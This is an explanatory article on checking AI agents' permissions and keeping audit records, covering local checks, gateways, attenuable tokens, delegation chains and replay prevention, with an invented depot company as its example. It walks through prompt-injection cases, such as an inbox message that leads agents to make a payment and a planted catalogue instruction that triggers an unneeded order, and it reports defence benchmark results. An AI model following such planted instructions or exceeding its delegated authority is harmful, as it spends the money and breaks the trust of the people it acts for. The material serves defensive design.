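# Checking AI agents' permissions locally or recording their actions centrally

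## Agents, permissions and records

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools. A tool is any ordinary software that the program lets the model use, such as a database, a payment service, an email account or a command line. An action is one tool call that reads, changes, sends or runs something outside the model. Agents can take thousands of actions that no person looks at beforehand, so an organisation that runs them usually wants a policy check before an action runs, to decide whether to allow it. It also wants a record from which someone can later work out what the agents did.

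A system can check an AI agent's permissions locally or through a central gateway. In a local check, a machine close to the agent makes the decision from data it already holds, with no network call. A gateway is a service that every action passes through, and it checks and records each one. Local checks are fast and keep working when the network fails. A gateway gives the people in charge one record and one place to stop an agent, but when the gateway is slow or down, everything behind it slows or stops too.

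### One action, from request to effect

In this invented example, a company distributes spare parts from 40 depots. Each depot is a node because it has a server that can allow or refuse actions itself. A depot manager who is running low on brake pads types a request asking an agent to order more from the usual supplier and spend no more than €2,000.

The agent's software sends this text to the model, together with a description of each available tool. The model first requests the stock level. It then produces a second request, which names the ordering tool and gives a supplier, part number, quantity and price. At this point, nothing outside the software has changed. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, explains that the model only emits a structured request, other code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The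 model reads the result and either requests another tool or finishes.

The policy check should happen between the request and the operation. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tests a system in which code wraps each tool, holds the call and asks a decision service about it. The service compares the call with the organisation's rules and returns one of three answers: allow, deny, or wait for a person's approval. For the brake pads, the rules would cover the supplier, the depot and the €2,000. If the answer is "allow", the code sends the order, and the company then owes the supplier money.

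Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a model's decision to call a tool is only a proposal, which the model shouldn't be left to check itself. The model works from a mixture of the manager's instructions, company policy, emails and web pages, and it may follow the wrong one. They accept that training can make bad proposals rarer, but it can't guarantee that none occur, and it leaves no evidence that anyone applied a policy. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) add that an agent doesn't necessarily have permission to use a tool just because the tool is on its list. Permission for one step doesn't carry over to the next either, so an agent allowed to read a document may not be allowed to send it to anyone.

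The manager has delegated a small part of their authority to the agent. Software can write the limits into a permission token, a signed statement of what its holder may do, to which resources, and until when. If the ordering agent hands the price comparison to a second agent, it should pass on a narrower permission, perhaps only the right to read supplier catalogues, which is called attenuation. The delegation chain is the sequence of grants from the manager, through one or more agents, to the action.

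Most tools run in the customer's own code, where the customer can check each call before it runs. But Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers. Those calls have usually finished by the time the customer's software receives the response, so a check at the depot comes too late. The customer can leave such a tool switched off or accept that Anthropic controls that step.

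### Stopping an action and accounting for it

Stopping a forbidden action and showing later what happened are separate jobs. A permission check has to finish within moments and may leave no record. To show later what happened, there must be a record that an oversight body can still understand months afterward. An oversight body is anyone outside the operating team with a right to examine what the agents did, such as an auditor, a regulator or an independent investigator. This distinction long predates AI agents. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* defines authorization as determining who is trusted for a purpose, and auditing as recording who did what to whom and examining it later.

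Permission checks can succeed when records fail, and the reverse. A log written after an action helps investigators, but as Surapani and colleagues point out, it can't prevent an irreversible side effect. Shaw gives an example in which the check succeeds and the record fails. An agent asks to refund 450 dollars, the check allows it, and the refund goes out. Then the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of writes. After the restart, the remaining records are consistent with one another, but an auditor can't find out who authorized the payment. The record lacks completeness, the property that every action taken appears in it.

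A record can also include actions that never happened. Shaw deliberately broke parts of the system and found that 4,548 decisions, 3.6% of the total, reached the requesting program after its two-second deadline. Where the program was set to refuse any call without a timely answer, the record contained an "allow" for an action that never ran. An investigator who treats recorded decisions as a list of completed actions will therefore make mistakes.

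One mechanism can, up to a point, both check agents' permissions and record their actions. In the design in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), a policy engine intercepts every proposed action. The engine already has the agent's identity, the proposed step and the decision at that point, so saving them takes little extra work. *Auditable Agents* (2026) supports a similar approach, but notes that software that intercepts actions tends to capture the program that made the call more reliably than the delegation chain behind it. This is a serious gap because the chain is needed to trace the action to a person. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments.

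The purpose of a record also affects what goes into it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) separates logging, which helps engineers find faults, from audit, which provides evidence for settling questions of responsibility. Many companies have plenty of logs and assume they will serve as audit evidence.

If a manager shares a password with an agent, the record can't show which of them acted. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues call this impersonation in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*. They compare it to telling a friend your secret code for a night club. The club can't tell the two of you apart, and you can't shut your friend out without changing your own code. With real delegation, the manager can cancel the agent's permission separately, and the record attributes each use to the agent. They argue that the agent still can't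 be the responsible party, since it may exist for only a few seconds, and that responsibility must fall on whoever gave it the task or on the people who supplied the agent, the model or the tools.

### The two pure designs

In the purely local design, each node holds the rules, makes its own decisions and keeps any history itself, with no central record. Open Policy Agent's *Management APIs*, part of the documentation for an open-source policy engine, describes the checking part of this design. A copy of the engine runs beside each service with its rules and data in memory, so decisions are quick and don't depend on a distant server. The weakness is that a node has no information about what happens elsewhere. For example, a depot can't tell that another depot accepted the same single-use permission a minute ago, or that head office cancelled it.

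In the pure gateway design, every action goes through one service. *aiAuthZ* (2026), for example, treats the machine that runs the agent as untrusted and keeps the rules, keys and audit record on a separate host, where a hijacked agent can't rewrite them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates a single gateway as simpler to operate and audit, but also as a single point of failure and a possible bottleneck. It also warns that a gateway controls only the calls that reach it. If an agent can run code inside a sandbox, an isolated area of a machine, what that code does may never pass through the gateway.

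The depot company runs 4,000 agents, about 100 per depot. Together they take 500 actions a second on average and 2,000 at peak. The average rate adds up to 43.2 million actions a day, which produce about 86 GB of records at 2 KB each. Some depots lose their connection for hours at a time.

If an average depot is offline for four hours, its agents miss or take about 180,000 actions, depending on the design. Under a pure gateway they take none, and the depot goes back to paper. Under the purely local design they take all of them, and head office has no record of them, even after the connection returns. Few companies would be happy with either result. Human approval doesn't solve this problem. The draft specification of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a person should always be able to deny a tool call. This is sensible for one user at one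 screen, but people can review only a tiny fraction of 500 calls a second.

Most real systems therefore mix the two designs, in different ways. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* describes engines that decide locally and upload their decisions in batches to a central server. If an upload fails, the engine tries again later. But an operator can also limit how many decisions are logged per second, and the engine drops events above that limit, so the central record may be missing events because of a setting rather than an attack.

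*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a central service write the rules but take no part in individual decisions. A "sidecar", a small separate program next to each agent, enforces the rules on everything the agent sends out. The paper's argument depends on this separation, because an agent open to manipulation can't be relied on to block its own leaks. Every local check must likewise run on the node but outside the agent's control.

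*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examined three measures (identifiers for agents, real-time monitoring and activity logs) in both centralised and decentralised arrangements. It used "decentralised" to describe agents that users run themselves, on their own or rented hardware, without a provider in the middle that can observe inputs and outputs, rather than to describe local policy checks. For those agents, it suggested that companies that rent out computing power or run the tools could apply the measures. A bank, for instance, could turn away agents that carry no trusted identifier. Two of the paper's points apply directly to the depots. Real-time monitoring doesn't require anyone to store logs, so the two jobs can again be separated. And if agents do much of a person's work, records about the agents become records about the person, so whoever holds a central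 record gains power over people as well as software.

### Four tools

A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a program computes from any piece of data. The common SHA-256 function produces a 32-byte hash. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. Someone who keeps the 32-byte hash of a 2 KB record in a safe place can detect any later change to the record.

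A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and hands out the public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the data and that nobody has altered it since. Producing a new signature requires the private key. A depot with no connection can therefore check a permission that head office signed yesterday.

A shared-key authentication code does a similar job to a signature but takes less computation. Both sides hold the same secret key, so anyone who can check a code can also forge one. If all 40 depots share a key, a thief who steals it from one depot can forge messages for the other 39. The code also cannot prove to an outsider which side produced it.

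An expiry time is a date and time inside a permission after which every node should refuse it. A node can check it without a network, using only a roughly correct clock, and for a depot that is cut off, it may be the only thing that ends a permission. Bucci and colleagues describe a balance between making a permission last long enough for the agent to be useful and keeping it short enough to limit the damage when something goes wrong.

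### What can go wrong

An agent may mistakenly order 2,000 brake pads when the manager needed 200, or repeat an order because the supplier's confirmation was lost. The €2,000 limit stops the oversized order. The repeated order is harder to catch because each order may be acceptable on its own. Neither design stops the agent from ordering the wrong part at a permitted price.

A manipulated agent follows someone else's instructions, usually because of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks for a summary of the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, but does not pass on the read-only limit. The payment tool then receives a valid credential and pays. Since every signature in this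 process could be genuine, the defence is a permission too narrow to allow payments.

A thief can also copy a permission. If a node requires only possession of the permission, the copy works as well as the original, perhaps at several depots at once. Presenting a valid permission again after it should have been used up is called replay, and local checks are particularly vulnerable to it.

An attacker who compromises a node controls the machine that checks permissions, and can use it to allow any action and to omit or invent records. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) notes that a compromised party could "verify, act, and never log." A central gateway avoids relying on each depot, provided the tools reject calls that arrive by any other route. But an attacker who takes over the gateway can compromise all 40 depots.

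A dishonest operator is the hardest case because the people who run the system already hold its keys and database, so they don't have to break in. After an embarrassing incident, they may want to alter the records. Moving the checks from the depots to a gateway doesn't prevent this, since the same people run both. An oversight body needs some evidence that the operator can't secretly change, so someone outside the company has to hold part of it before the incident happens.

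## Issuing permissions that a node can check offline

A depot server that has lost its connection can check a permission only if everything it needs is already on the server or inside the permission token. So the token has to contain the limits, proof of who set them, and every grant between the manager and the agent presenting the token.

To issue a token, the manager signs in, and the company's software confirms that managers at this depot may order parts. The software then writes a token stating what the agent may do, on what, up to what amount and until when. It signs the token and gives it to the program that runs the agent. The model doesn't need to see it. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) recommends keeping private keys and credentials in a "wallet", a separate program that presents them on the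 agent's behalf. Because the model never has the keys, a prompt injection can't get it to reveal them.

### Narrowing a token with a shared secret

Passing on part of a permission is harder than issuing it. Editing an ordinary signed token breaks its signature, so an agent that wants to give a second agent only part of its permission must get a new token from the issuer, which may be impossible at a depot with no connection.

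Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, solved this with a chain of authentication codes. A macaroon is a token made up of an identifier, a list of restrictions and a single code. The service that will later check the token picks a secret root key, K, and computes a first code from the identifier. Each added restriction then gets a new code, and the key for the new code is the previous code:

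```
code0 = HMAC(K, identifier)
code1 = HMAC(code0, "supplier = usual supplier")
code2 = HMAC(code1, "amount per order <= 2,000 euros")
```

HMAC is a standard way to compute an authentication code from a key and a message. The finished token contains the identifier, both restrictions and code2, but not K or the earlier codes.

Anyone who holds this token can add a third restriction, because they have code2 and can use it as the next key. They can't remove the €2,000 limit, because they would need code1, and nobody knows a practical way to compute code1 from code2. To check the token, the service recomputes the whole chain from K and compares the result with the code in the token. It then tests every restriction against the request.

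A verifier needs K to recompute the chain, but anyone who has K can also compute code0 and build a new token with no restrictions. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that only the service that created a macaroon can check it. This is no problem for an online storage service that issues tokens for its own files. But if 40 depots have to check tokens from head office, each depot needs K, with all the risks of a shared key.

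The company could give each depot a different root key. This would limit the damage from a stolen key to one depot, but each token would work only at the depot whose key issued it.

A macaroon can also require a third party's confirmation, for example from a service that scans for abuse or looks up cancelled permissions. The holder has to fetch a fresh proof and present it with the token. This is useful in a data centre, but it makes the check depend on the network again.

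### Narrowing a token with public keys

Biscuit, an open-source token format, allows the same offline narrowing without a shared secret. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts the project, lists version 6.0.0 from June 2025 and implementations in Rust, Java, Haskell, Python and JavaScript.

A Biscuit consists of blocks. Head office writes the first block, which lists the agent's rights, and generates a fresh key pair for whoever adds the next one. It signs the first block and the fresh public key together with its root private key, and attaches the fresh private key to the token. The ordering agent's software can use that attached key to sign a second block, which contains further restrictions and another fresh public key. It then throws away the old private key and attaches the new one before passing the token on.

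The recipient can add a third block in the same way. It can't remove the second block, because a token that ends at the first must include the private key that the ordering agent threw away. A holder can also seal a token so that nobody can narrow it further. Biscuit's Haskell code does this by replacing the last private key with a signature, which proves that the holder knew the key.

A depot needs only head office's public key to check every block in a token. It verifies the first block with that key, then verifies each later block with the public key contained in the block before it. A thief who copies the public key from a depot can read and check tokens but can't issue any.

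The Rust library's documentation gives a small example. The first block grants rights over three files, including permission to read and write the first file and to read the second. The second block restricts the token to reading the first file. With both blocks, the token is 385 bytes. The library accepts a request to read the first file but refuses requests to write to it or to read the second file, although the first block permits both. Every check in every block has to succeed, and the format prevents later blocks from adding rights to those in the first.

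### A delegation chain at the depot

Suppose the manager gives the ordering agent permission to read catalogues and buy brake parts until the evening. The ordering agent compares prices, then hands the purchase to a buying agent, giving it narrower permission. The buying agent makes two requests.

| | Manager's grant | Ordering agent's grant | First request, 14:10 | Second request, 14:20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
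| Action | Read catalogue, place order | Place order | Place order | Place order |
| Object | Brake parts, usual supplier | Brake pads, usual supplier | Brake pads, usual supplier | Brake pads, usual supplier |
| Amount per order | Up to €2,000 | Up to €600 | €560 | €900 |
| Valid until | 18:00 | 15:00 | | |
| Result | | | Allowed | Refused |

For the first request, the depot server verifies both signatures, then compares the action, part, supplier, amount and time with both grants. It finds no conflict and sends the order. The second request fits the manager's grant but exceeds the ordering agent's limit of €600, so the server refuses it. The server has to calculate the amount from the order it is about to send, because a manipulated agent could report a lower figure.

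Using only the token and a roughly correct clock, a node can check whether this action, on this object, for this amount, is allowed now, but it can't check anything that depends on other events. The buying agent could place four orders of €560, a total of €2,240, and each would pass. The ordering agent could also give ten agents a €600 limit each, because attenuation compares each grant only with its parent, not with the other nine. The depot can count its own orders, but it has no information about orders or cancellations elsewhere.

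*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) also separates what can be checked offline from what requires current records. Its signed token specifies the agent, the action, the resource, the expiry time and the initial number of permitted calls, all of which a verifier can authenticate without contacting the issuer. But the gateway in front of the tools must also check and update records of how many calls remain and whether anyone has revoked the token.

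### Four systems for AI agents

Prakash (2026) designed and tested the Agent Identity Protocol in *AIP*. The protocol uses an ordinary signed token when a person grants permissions directly to one agent, and a Biscuit when agents delegate further. Each agent that delegates must sign the grant with its own key and state why it is delegating. In one example, a coordinating agent starts with access to every tool and a budget of $5. It gives a research agent search, browsing and a budget of 50 cents, and the research agent gives a short-lived helper search and a budget of 10 cents. The budgets are ceilings written into each token, but Prakash leaves it to the software that runs the agents to add up what they spend.

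AGENTCAP issues a separate token for each proposed tool call. Before signing, a policy engine checks seven conditions, such as whether the agent has completed the required earlier steps. The sample rule for sending money produces a token that lasts 30 seconds and permits one call. An agent can delegate a token, but only under a strict definition of attenuation. If the parent token has action a, resource r, call budget b, expiry e and remaining delegation depth d, the child must satisfy

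a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d.

The last condition guarantees that every delegation chain ends. The first two prevent an agent from narrowing "brake parts" to "brake pads" by itself, as the ordering agent did above. It would have to ask the policy engine for a new token.

Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, takes a different approach with Human Delegation Provenance, which records delegation without restricting it. The token contains the person's authorization in ordinary language, and each agent appends an entry that summarises what it is about to do. The signature on each entry covers all the earlier ones, so changing one entry breaks its signature and every later one. A verifier works offline through seven steps:

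1. Check the protocol version.
2. Check the expiry time.
3. Verify the signature on the original authorization.
4. Look for gaps or duplicates in the numbering of the entries.
5. Verify the signature on each entry.
6. Compare the length of the chain with the permitted maximum.
7. Check that the token belongs to the current session.

None of these steps compares the action with what the person authorized. A token that authorizes brake pads would pass all seven when attached to an order for tyres, so the depot's own software would have to catch the difference. In version 0.1 the issuer's key also signs every entry, so a signature shows that the issuer recorded a step, but not that a particular agent took it. A depot without a connection can verify a chain but can't extend it, unless someone has left a copy of the issuer's private key there.

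*Vouchsafe* (Kuri, 2025) proposes a system with no central issuer. Each identity contains a hash of its own public key, so a verifier can check that the two match without looking anything up. People and agents sign separate statements that vouch for earlier statements for named purposes. The verifier has a list of identities it trusts and the purposes for which it trusts each one. It accepts a request if a single chain of statements leads back to a trusted identity and every link includes the requested purpose.

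The purposes are plain text labels. A label can cover ordering parts, but Vouchsafe can't compare an order with a €2,000 limit, so the depot would need other software for that. The underlying model also doesn't include expiry times. Kuri left them out because some sites have no reliable clock, though an application with one can discard old statements before the check.

### How fast the checks are

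AIP and AGENTCAP have measured verification times. Those for AIP are averages, and those for AGENTCAP are medians over 10,000 runs.

| Source | System and chain length | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Prakash | AIP, direct grant | 0.049 ms in Rust, 0.189 ms in Python |
| Prakash | AIP, five delegations | 0.745 ms in Rust, 0.447 ms in Python |
| Suresh and Gao | AGENTCAP, one token | 0.080 ms |
| Suresh and Gao | AGENTCAP, three-level chain | 0.151 ms |
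| Dalugoda | HDP, ten entries | Under 2 ms, with no test described |
| Kuri | Vouchsafe | No timings reported |

The HDP figure is plausible. Dalugoda reports that one signature check takes under 0.1 ms, and ten entries plus the original authorization need eleven checks, or about 1.1 ms. Even at the depot company's peak of 2,000 actions a second and the slowest measured time in the table, verification would occupy only about one and a half processor cores across all 40 depots. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes to an AIP token, so size isn't a problem either.

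Prakash ran all the AIP tests on one Apple computer, with requests travelling between programs on that machine. The tests measure the overhead of the cryptography and the protocol, but not performance on slow networks or under sustained load. Checking a permission can also require a network connection. If an AIP identity is tied to a web address, the verifier fetches the issuer's public key from that address, so a depot that expects to lose its connection has to store the key beforehand.

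### What the attack tests measured

Prakash also tried six attacks on AIP, 100 times each, and it rejected all 600 attempts. The attacks were using a tool outside the grant, delegating too many times, presenting an expired token, using the wrong key, leaving out the reason for delegating, and altering a token. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six, but not the excess delegation or the missing reason.

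The 600 out of 600 result is less impressive than it sounds, because repeating the same attack on a fixed rule adds little, so it is closer to six tests. The two attacks that only AIP stopped break rules that AIP itself introduced, and a token format without those rules was bound to miss them. The rule about reasons is also weak, since an agent can satisfy it with any text. The tests do show that the software enforces its own rules. They don't cover someone reusing a stolen token before it expires, which AIP alone doesn't prevent.

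Suresh and Gao put AGENTCAP through a harder test, using AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two public collections of tasks in which planted text is meant to turn an agent against its user. They ran each task with and without AGENTCAP on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. AGENTCAP cut the share of AgentDojo's 949 attacks that succeeded from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent's 1,054 attacks, it cut the share from 23.2% to 8.6% with GPT-4o and from 12.0% to zero with GPT-5.4. But the agents also completed fewer AgentDojo tasks with AGENTCAP when there was no attack, by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 points with GPT-5.4.

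These are single runs, and the attackers didn't adapt to the defence. The runs also don't separate the effect of the tokens' signatures from that of the policy engine's checks before signing. The checks probably provided most of the protection, because a manipulated agent requests its token through the normal route. A depot would get the same protection offline only if it ran its own policy engine, with its own rules and signing key.

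### The case for checking locally

The designers of these systems give several reasons for local checks, and speed is the weakest of them. Prakash timed a delegation between two agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. Over ten runs, creating, delegating and verifying the token took 2.35 ms out of an average of 2,749 ms, and the model accounted for nearly all the rest. A network check that took 50 ms would add less than 2% to the total. Delay matters more when an agent runs a program that makes hundreds of tool calls without going back to the model.

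Disconnected sites are a much better reason for checking permissions offline. Kuri's examples are disaster response, field operations and facilities that deliberately have no outside connection, where a system that must consult a server stops working when people need it most. The depots face a milder version of this problem whenever they lose their connection. Kuri also argues that an attacker can block or impersonate any server a verifier has to consult.

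Prakash prefers tokens that last less than an hour, because a stolen one soon becomes useless. But a depot that is offline for four hours would have no valid tokens after the first hour. HDP's default of 24 hours would cover the outage, but would leave a stolen token usable for most of a day.

Attenuation offers a way around this. Each morning, head office could sign a 24-hour token for the depot's server, limited to that depot's usual suppliers and order sizes. The server could then issue the managers' agents narrower tokens that expire after 15 minutes, even while offline. A thief who copied an agent's token would have only minutes to use it. Taking over the server would allow more harm, but only until the server's token expired and within the limits head office had set for that depot, provided the other nodes checked them.

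Subramanian and Sengupta, by contrast, think an online check of each token's validity is usually worth the delay, since networks are available nearly everywhere. They accept that a purely offline check makes it extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to cancel a permission. They are probably right for an agent at head office. But a depot that regularly loses its connection for hours needs a rule for what its agents may do while offline.

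Local checks also help when organisations have no shared authority. Suppose the supplier wants to know whether an agent may order on the depot company's behalf. OAuth is the most widely used system for giving software limited access to an account. Prakash notes that it requires each organisation to have its own authorization server, and that one organisation can't verify another's tokens without a prior arrangement. With a public-key token, the supplier needs only the depot company's public key to check the whole chain itself. It must still confirm that the key belongs to the company and decide how large an order to accept on that basis. Vouchsafe leaves both decisions to whoever runs the verifier, and a supplier that trusts a key too broadly will get wrong answers even if the check works correctly.

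### Authority and intention

A valid delegation chain proves that someone with the right key authorized this kind of action, but not that a person wanted this particular one. Suppose someone plants an instruction in the supplier's catalogue for agents to order extra brake pads as a reserve. The buying agent follows it and orders €560 worth that the depot doesn't need. The server sends the order because the part, supplier, amount and time all fit both grants and every signature is genuine.

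The designers acknowledge this. Prakash says a token can't prevent misuse that stays within a granted permission, and Kuri says a signature establishes who made a statement, not whether it is true. Dalugoda points out that in HDP an injected instruction can cause a legitimate agent to record a false summary of its own action, which the protocol alone can't detect. The manager's signature on the grant can't show whether they read the terms, because their software probably signed it after a click.

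Patil (2026) tried to check the intention as well in *SentinelAgent*, which enforces seven properties on a delegation chain. Six are fixed rules, such as the rule that authority can only narrow. The seventh requires that each delegated task still serve the purpose of the original request. SentinelAgent tests this with a keyword filter and a language model that looks for contradictions between the descriptions of the task and the request.

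Without special training, that model caught 1.7% of malicious delegations. After training on 190 examples from government work, it caught 88.3%. But when Patil carefully reworded the attacks, 20 of 23 got through the intention check (a 13% detection rate). The other rules still limited those attacks to permitted tools and permitted kinds of output.

Patil also argues that no fixed procedure could do this job without errors as long as people describe tasks in ordinary language. The argument draws on Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can decide, for every other program, whether its behaviour has a given nontrivial property. Patil concedes that this is an analogy and not a proof, since a sentence isn't a program. The conclusion may not need the theorem, because an instruction like "Order more brake pads" doesn't specify whether the manager would still want them if a delivery had arrived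 at noon. There may be no settled intention for a checker to find.

AGENTCAP checks where particular values came from instead of judging the intention as a whole. Its policy can mark the recipient of a payment as sensitive. If the account number appears only in an untrusted document, and not in the user's request or another trusted source, the engine doesn't issue the token. The rule is fixed, so rewording the attack doesn't help, but it depends on someone having marked the right values. With GPT-4o, some attacks that still succeeded used values that the policy didn't protect, or entered through fields that nobody had labelled as untrusted. At the depot, the rule would block a payment to a planted bank account, but not an unnecessary order from the usual supplier.

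The remaining option is to match the grant more closely to what the person wants. A manipulated agent can do much less with a token for "40 sets of these pads, once, today" than with one for brake parts up to €2,000. At the extreme, though, the manager would have to sign every action, which leaves little reason to use an agent.

Subramanian and Sengupta illustrate a compromise with a $5,000 holiday. The traveller first gives a coordinating agent permission to find and hold bookings but not to pay for them, and the coordinator gives a flight agent a limit of $1,500. Once the bookings are held, the traveller sees the whole plan. If they approve it, the coordinator cancels the first tokens and issues new ones that allow payment, with more precise amounts. The depot could do the same with large orders. Its agents would fill a basket during the day under a broad permission, and the manager would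 sign a narrow permission for the exact contents before anything went to the supplier.

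## Stopping a permission from being used twice across many nodes

Suppose the depot manager signs a permission for one order of 40 sets of brake pads. The depot server checks it and sends the order. A minute later, someone presents the same permission again. The signature is still genuine, the order still fits the terms and the permission hasn't expired, so every check described so far passes a second time. To catch the replay, the server must keep a record that it already accepted this permission.

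Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, write these as two separate parts of one rule. A gateway accepts a request x with a proof π only if both parts hold:

Accept(x, π) = Verify(x, π) ∧ Fresh(n, t, N)

The proof works like a signature. "Verify" needs only the request, the proof and some fixed public data, so 40 servers can each run it alone and always agree. "Fresh" requires the gateway to store N, the set of nonces it has already accepted. A nonce is a unique value (usually a long random number) that lets a checker recognise a repeat. A request with nonce n and time t is fresh if n isn't in N and t falls within an allowed window. The gateway then adds n to N, so the same request fails next time.

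The signature or proof has to cover the nonce. Otherwise a thief could make an old permission look fresh by attaching a new nonce to it.

The server must also look up the nonce and record it in one indivisible step. If these are separate steps, two copies that arrive together can both pass the lookup before the server records either. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) solves this with an ordinary PostgreSQL database. Its table of used nonces can't contain duplicate rows, so the database accepts one copy and rejects the other.

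### What the memory costs

A server can delete a nonce once the permission has expired, because the expiry check will reject any later copy. If permissions last 300 seconds, the depot company's peak of 2,000 actions a second requires storing 2,000 × 300 = 600,000 nonces. At 32 bytes each, the size of a SHA-256 hash, they take up 19.2 MB. A depot that loses its connection for hours may need permissions that last all day. The company would then have to store 43.2 million nonces, or about 1.4 GB, which still fits on one server.

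Sharing the nonces between depots is much harder than storing them. If each depot records only the nonces it receives, a thief can use the manager's permission once at each of the 40 depots and order 1,600 sets of pads.

The depots could copy every nonce to one another. Each accepted nonce would go to 39 other depots, which makes 2,000 × 39 = 78,000 messages a second. If each depot instead sent every other depot one batch a second, the total would fall to 40 × 39 = 1,560 messages a second, with about 50 nonces in each. But another depot could then accept a copy of the permission before the next batch arrived. Sending each nonce immediately shortens this delay but doesn't eliminate it. To prevent reuse during the delay, a depot has to wait for replies before it acts, and it can't get replies when its connection is down.

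### Why separated depots can't all accept a permission

Suppose the Lyon and Turin depots can't exchange messages, and consider three cases:

1. Someone presents the permission only at Lyon.
2. Someone presents it only at Turin.
3. Someone presents it at both.

For the permission to work at either depot, Lyon must accept it in case 1 and Turin must accept it in case 2. But in case 3, Lyon receives the same information as in case 1 and Turin the same as in case 2, so both accept and the supplier gets two orders.

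A better algorithm can't fix this, because it would have the same information to work with. Random choice doesn't help either, because if each depot independently accepts half the time, both accept in a quarter of cases. To guarantee single use, at least one of the two must always refuse. This is an instance of the CAP theorem in computer science: a system split by a network failure can't keep all its parts both consistent and available.

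The depots could require agreement from a majority, since any two groups of 21 depots out of 40 have at least one member in common. During a failure, a connected group of 21 could still accept permissions, but a depot on its own couldn't. A depot could accept a permission while cut off only if the company had decided beforehand that no other depot may accept it.

### What internet standards require

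DPoP is an extension to OAuth that makes stolen access tokens less useful. The program that holds a token must use its private key to sign a short proof for each request. The proof contains a unique identifier, the time, the web address and the type of request. *RFC 9449*, the Internet Engineering Task Force standard that defines DPoP, requires servers to accept a proof only for a limited time, preferably seconds or minutes. During that time, a server can store the identifier and refuse any proof that repeats it.

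The standard doesn't require this storage. According to the standard, strict single use may not be feasible when several servers behind one address share no state. Those servers can rely only on the short time limit. A server can tighten that limit by sending the program an unpredictable value to include in its next proof, so that nobody can sign proofs far in advance. The standard calls this value a nonce, but a program may use it many times, so servers detect repeats by the unique identifier instead.

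TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, has a similar problem. Version 1.3 lets a returning client send "early data" in its first message, without waiting for the server to reply, but an attacker can copy that message and send it again. *RFC 9846* (Rescorla, July 2026), which replaced the original standard, RFC 8446, requires at minimum that each server instance accept the same early data no more than once. An attacker can therefore replay it no more times than there are instances, which for the depots is the same limit of 40.

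Rescorla recommends going further where possible. A server can delete each session ticket from a shared database after its first use. If a shared database is impractical, one storage zone can be responsible for each ticket, while all the others refuse early data that comes with it. Since clients can't tell which protection a server has, they may send only early data that is safe to repeat.

TLS servers can be strict because a refusal causes little delay. The client completes the normal handshake and sends the data again. If a cut-off depot refuses an order, though, the order may have to wait for hours.

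### Where to keep the memory

With one shared store, every depot checks the same database before it acts. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) designed such a store for the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*. Under AP2, an agent pays by presenting a mandate, a signed permission for a particular transaction. The protocol covers signatures and expiry, but doesn't require anyone to record which mandates agents have used.

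The verifier sits in front of the merchant's payment system. It checks the mandate's signature and age, then whether the mandate belongs to this task, agent and merchant. Finally, in a single atomic operation, it checks whether the nonce is already in the database and stores it if not. If the nonce was already there, the verifier refuses the request. The database deletes each nonce after the window ends.

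In simulations, the verifier blocked every attack, while a version that checked only signatures and expiry blocked none. Attackers could still redirect a mandate to another merchant if the verifier used only the nonce check, or repeat a payment at the same merchant if it used only the context check. At 10,000 requests a second, verification took about 3.8 ms on average, including about 1 ms for the nonce store.

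Lan and colleagues also report that the store needed only about 12 MB with a 300-second window. But the test lasted 10 seconds, so the window never filled. The test produced at most 100,000 nonces, which took about 120 bytes each. At the same rate, a full window would hold 3 million nonces and take about 360 MB, which is manageable but 30 times the reported figure.

The published algorithm can also let someone use a mandate twice. It rejects mandates that are too old but not those dated in the future, and it deletes each nonce a fixed time after first use. If the window is five minutes and the issuer's clock runs ten minutes fast, the database would delete the nonce while the mandate was still valid. The database should keep each nonce until the mandate expires.

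A shared store leaves a cut-off depot unable to accept any single-use permission. The company could instead use each nonce's hash to assign it a home depot, the only one that would record it, much like Rescorla's responsible storage zones. About 39 in 40 requests would still have to cross the network, but at peak that means 1,950 queries and as many replies a second, far fewer than 78,000 messages. A cut-off depot could accept only the roughly 1 in 40 permissions assigned to it.

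It makes more sense to write the depot's name into the token and have every other depot refuse the token. The named depot can then detect repeats from its own memory, even offline. The prototype in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) works with this approach, because it can use a nonce store at one verifier but has no store shared between verifiers. But if the Lyon server breaks down, the manager can't use the permission in Turin.

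A counter further reduces how much the verifier has to remember. *PACE* (2026), a system for controlling agents' tool calls, gives each authorization a sequence number, and the verifier accepts only the next number in the sequence. Copies of old authorizations have the wrong number, so the verifier has to remember only the last number it accepted. But if number 17 goes missing, the verifier can't accept number 18 until 17 arrives. Using a token at Lyon also doesn't advance the counter at Turin, so the token still has to name a depot.

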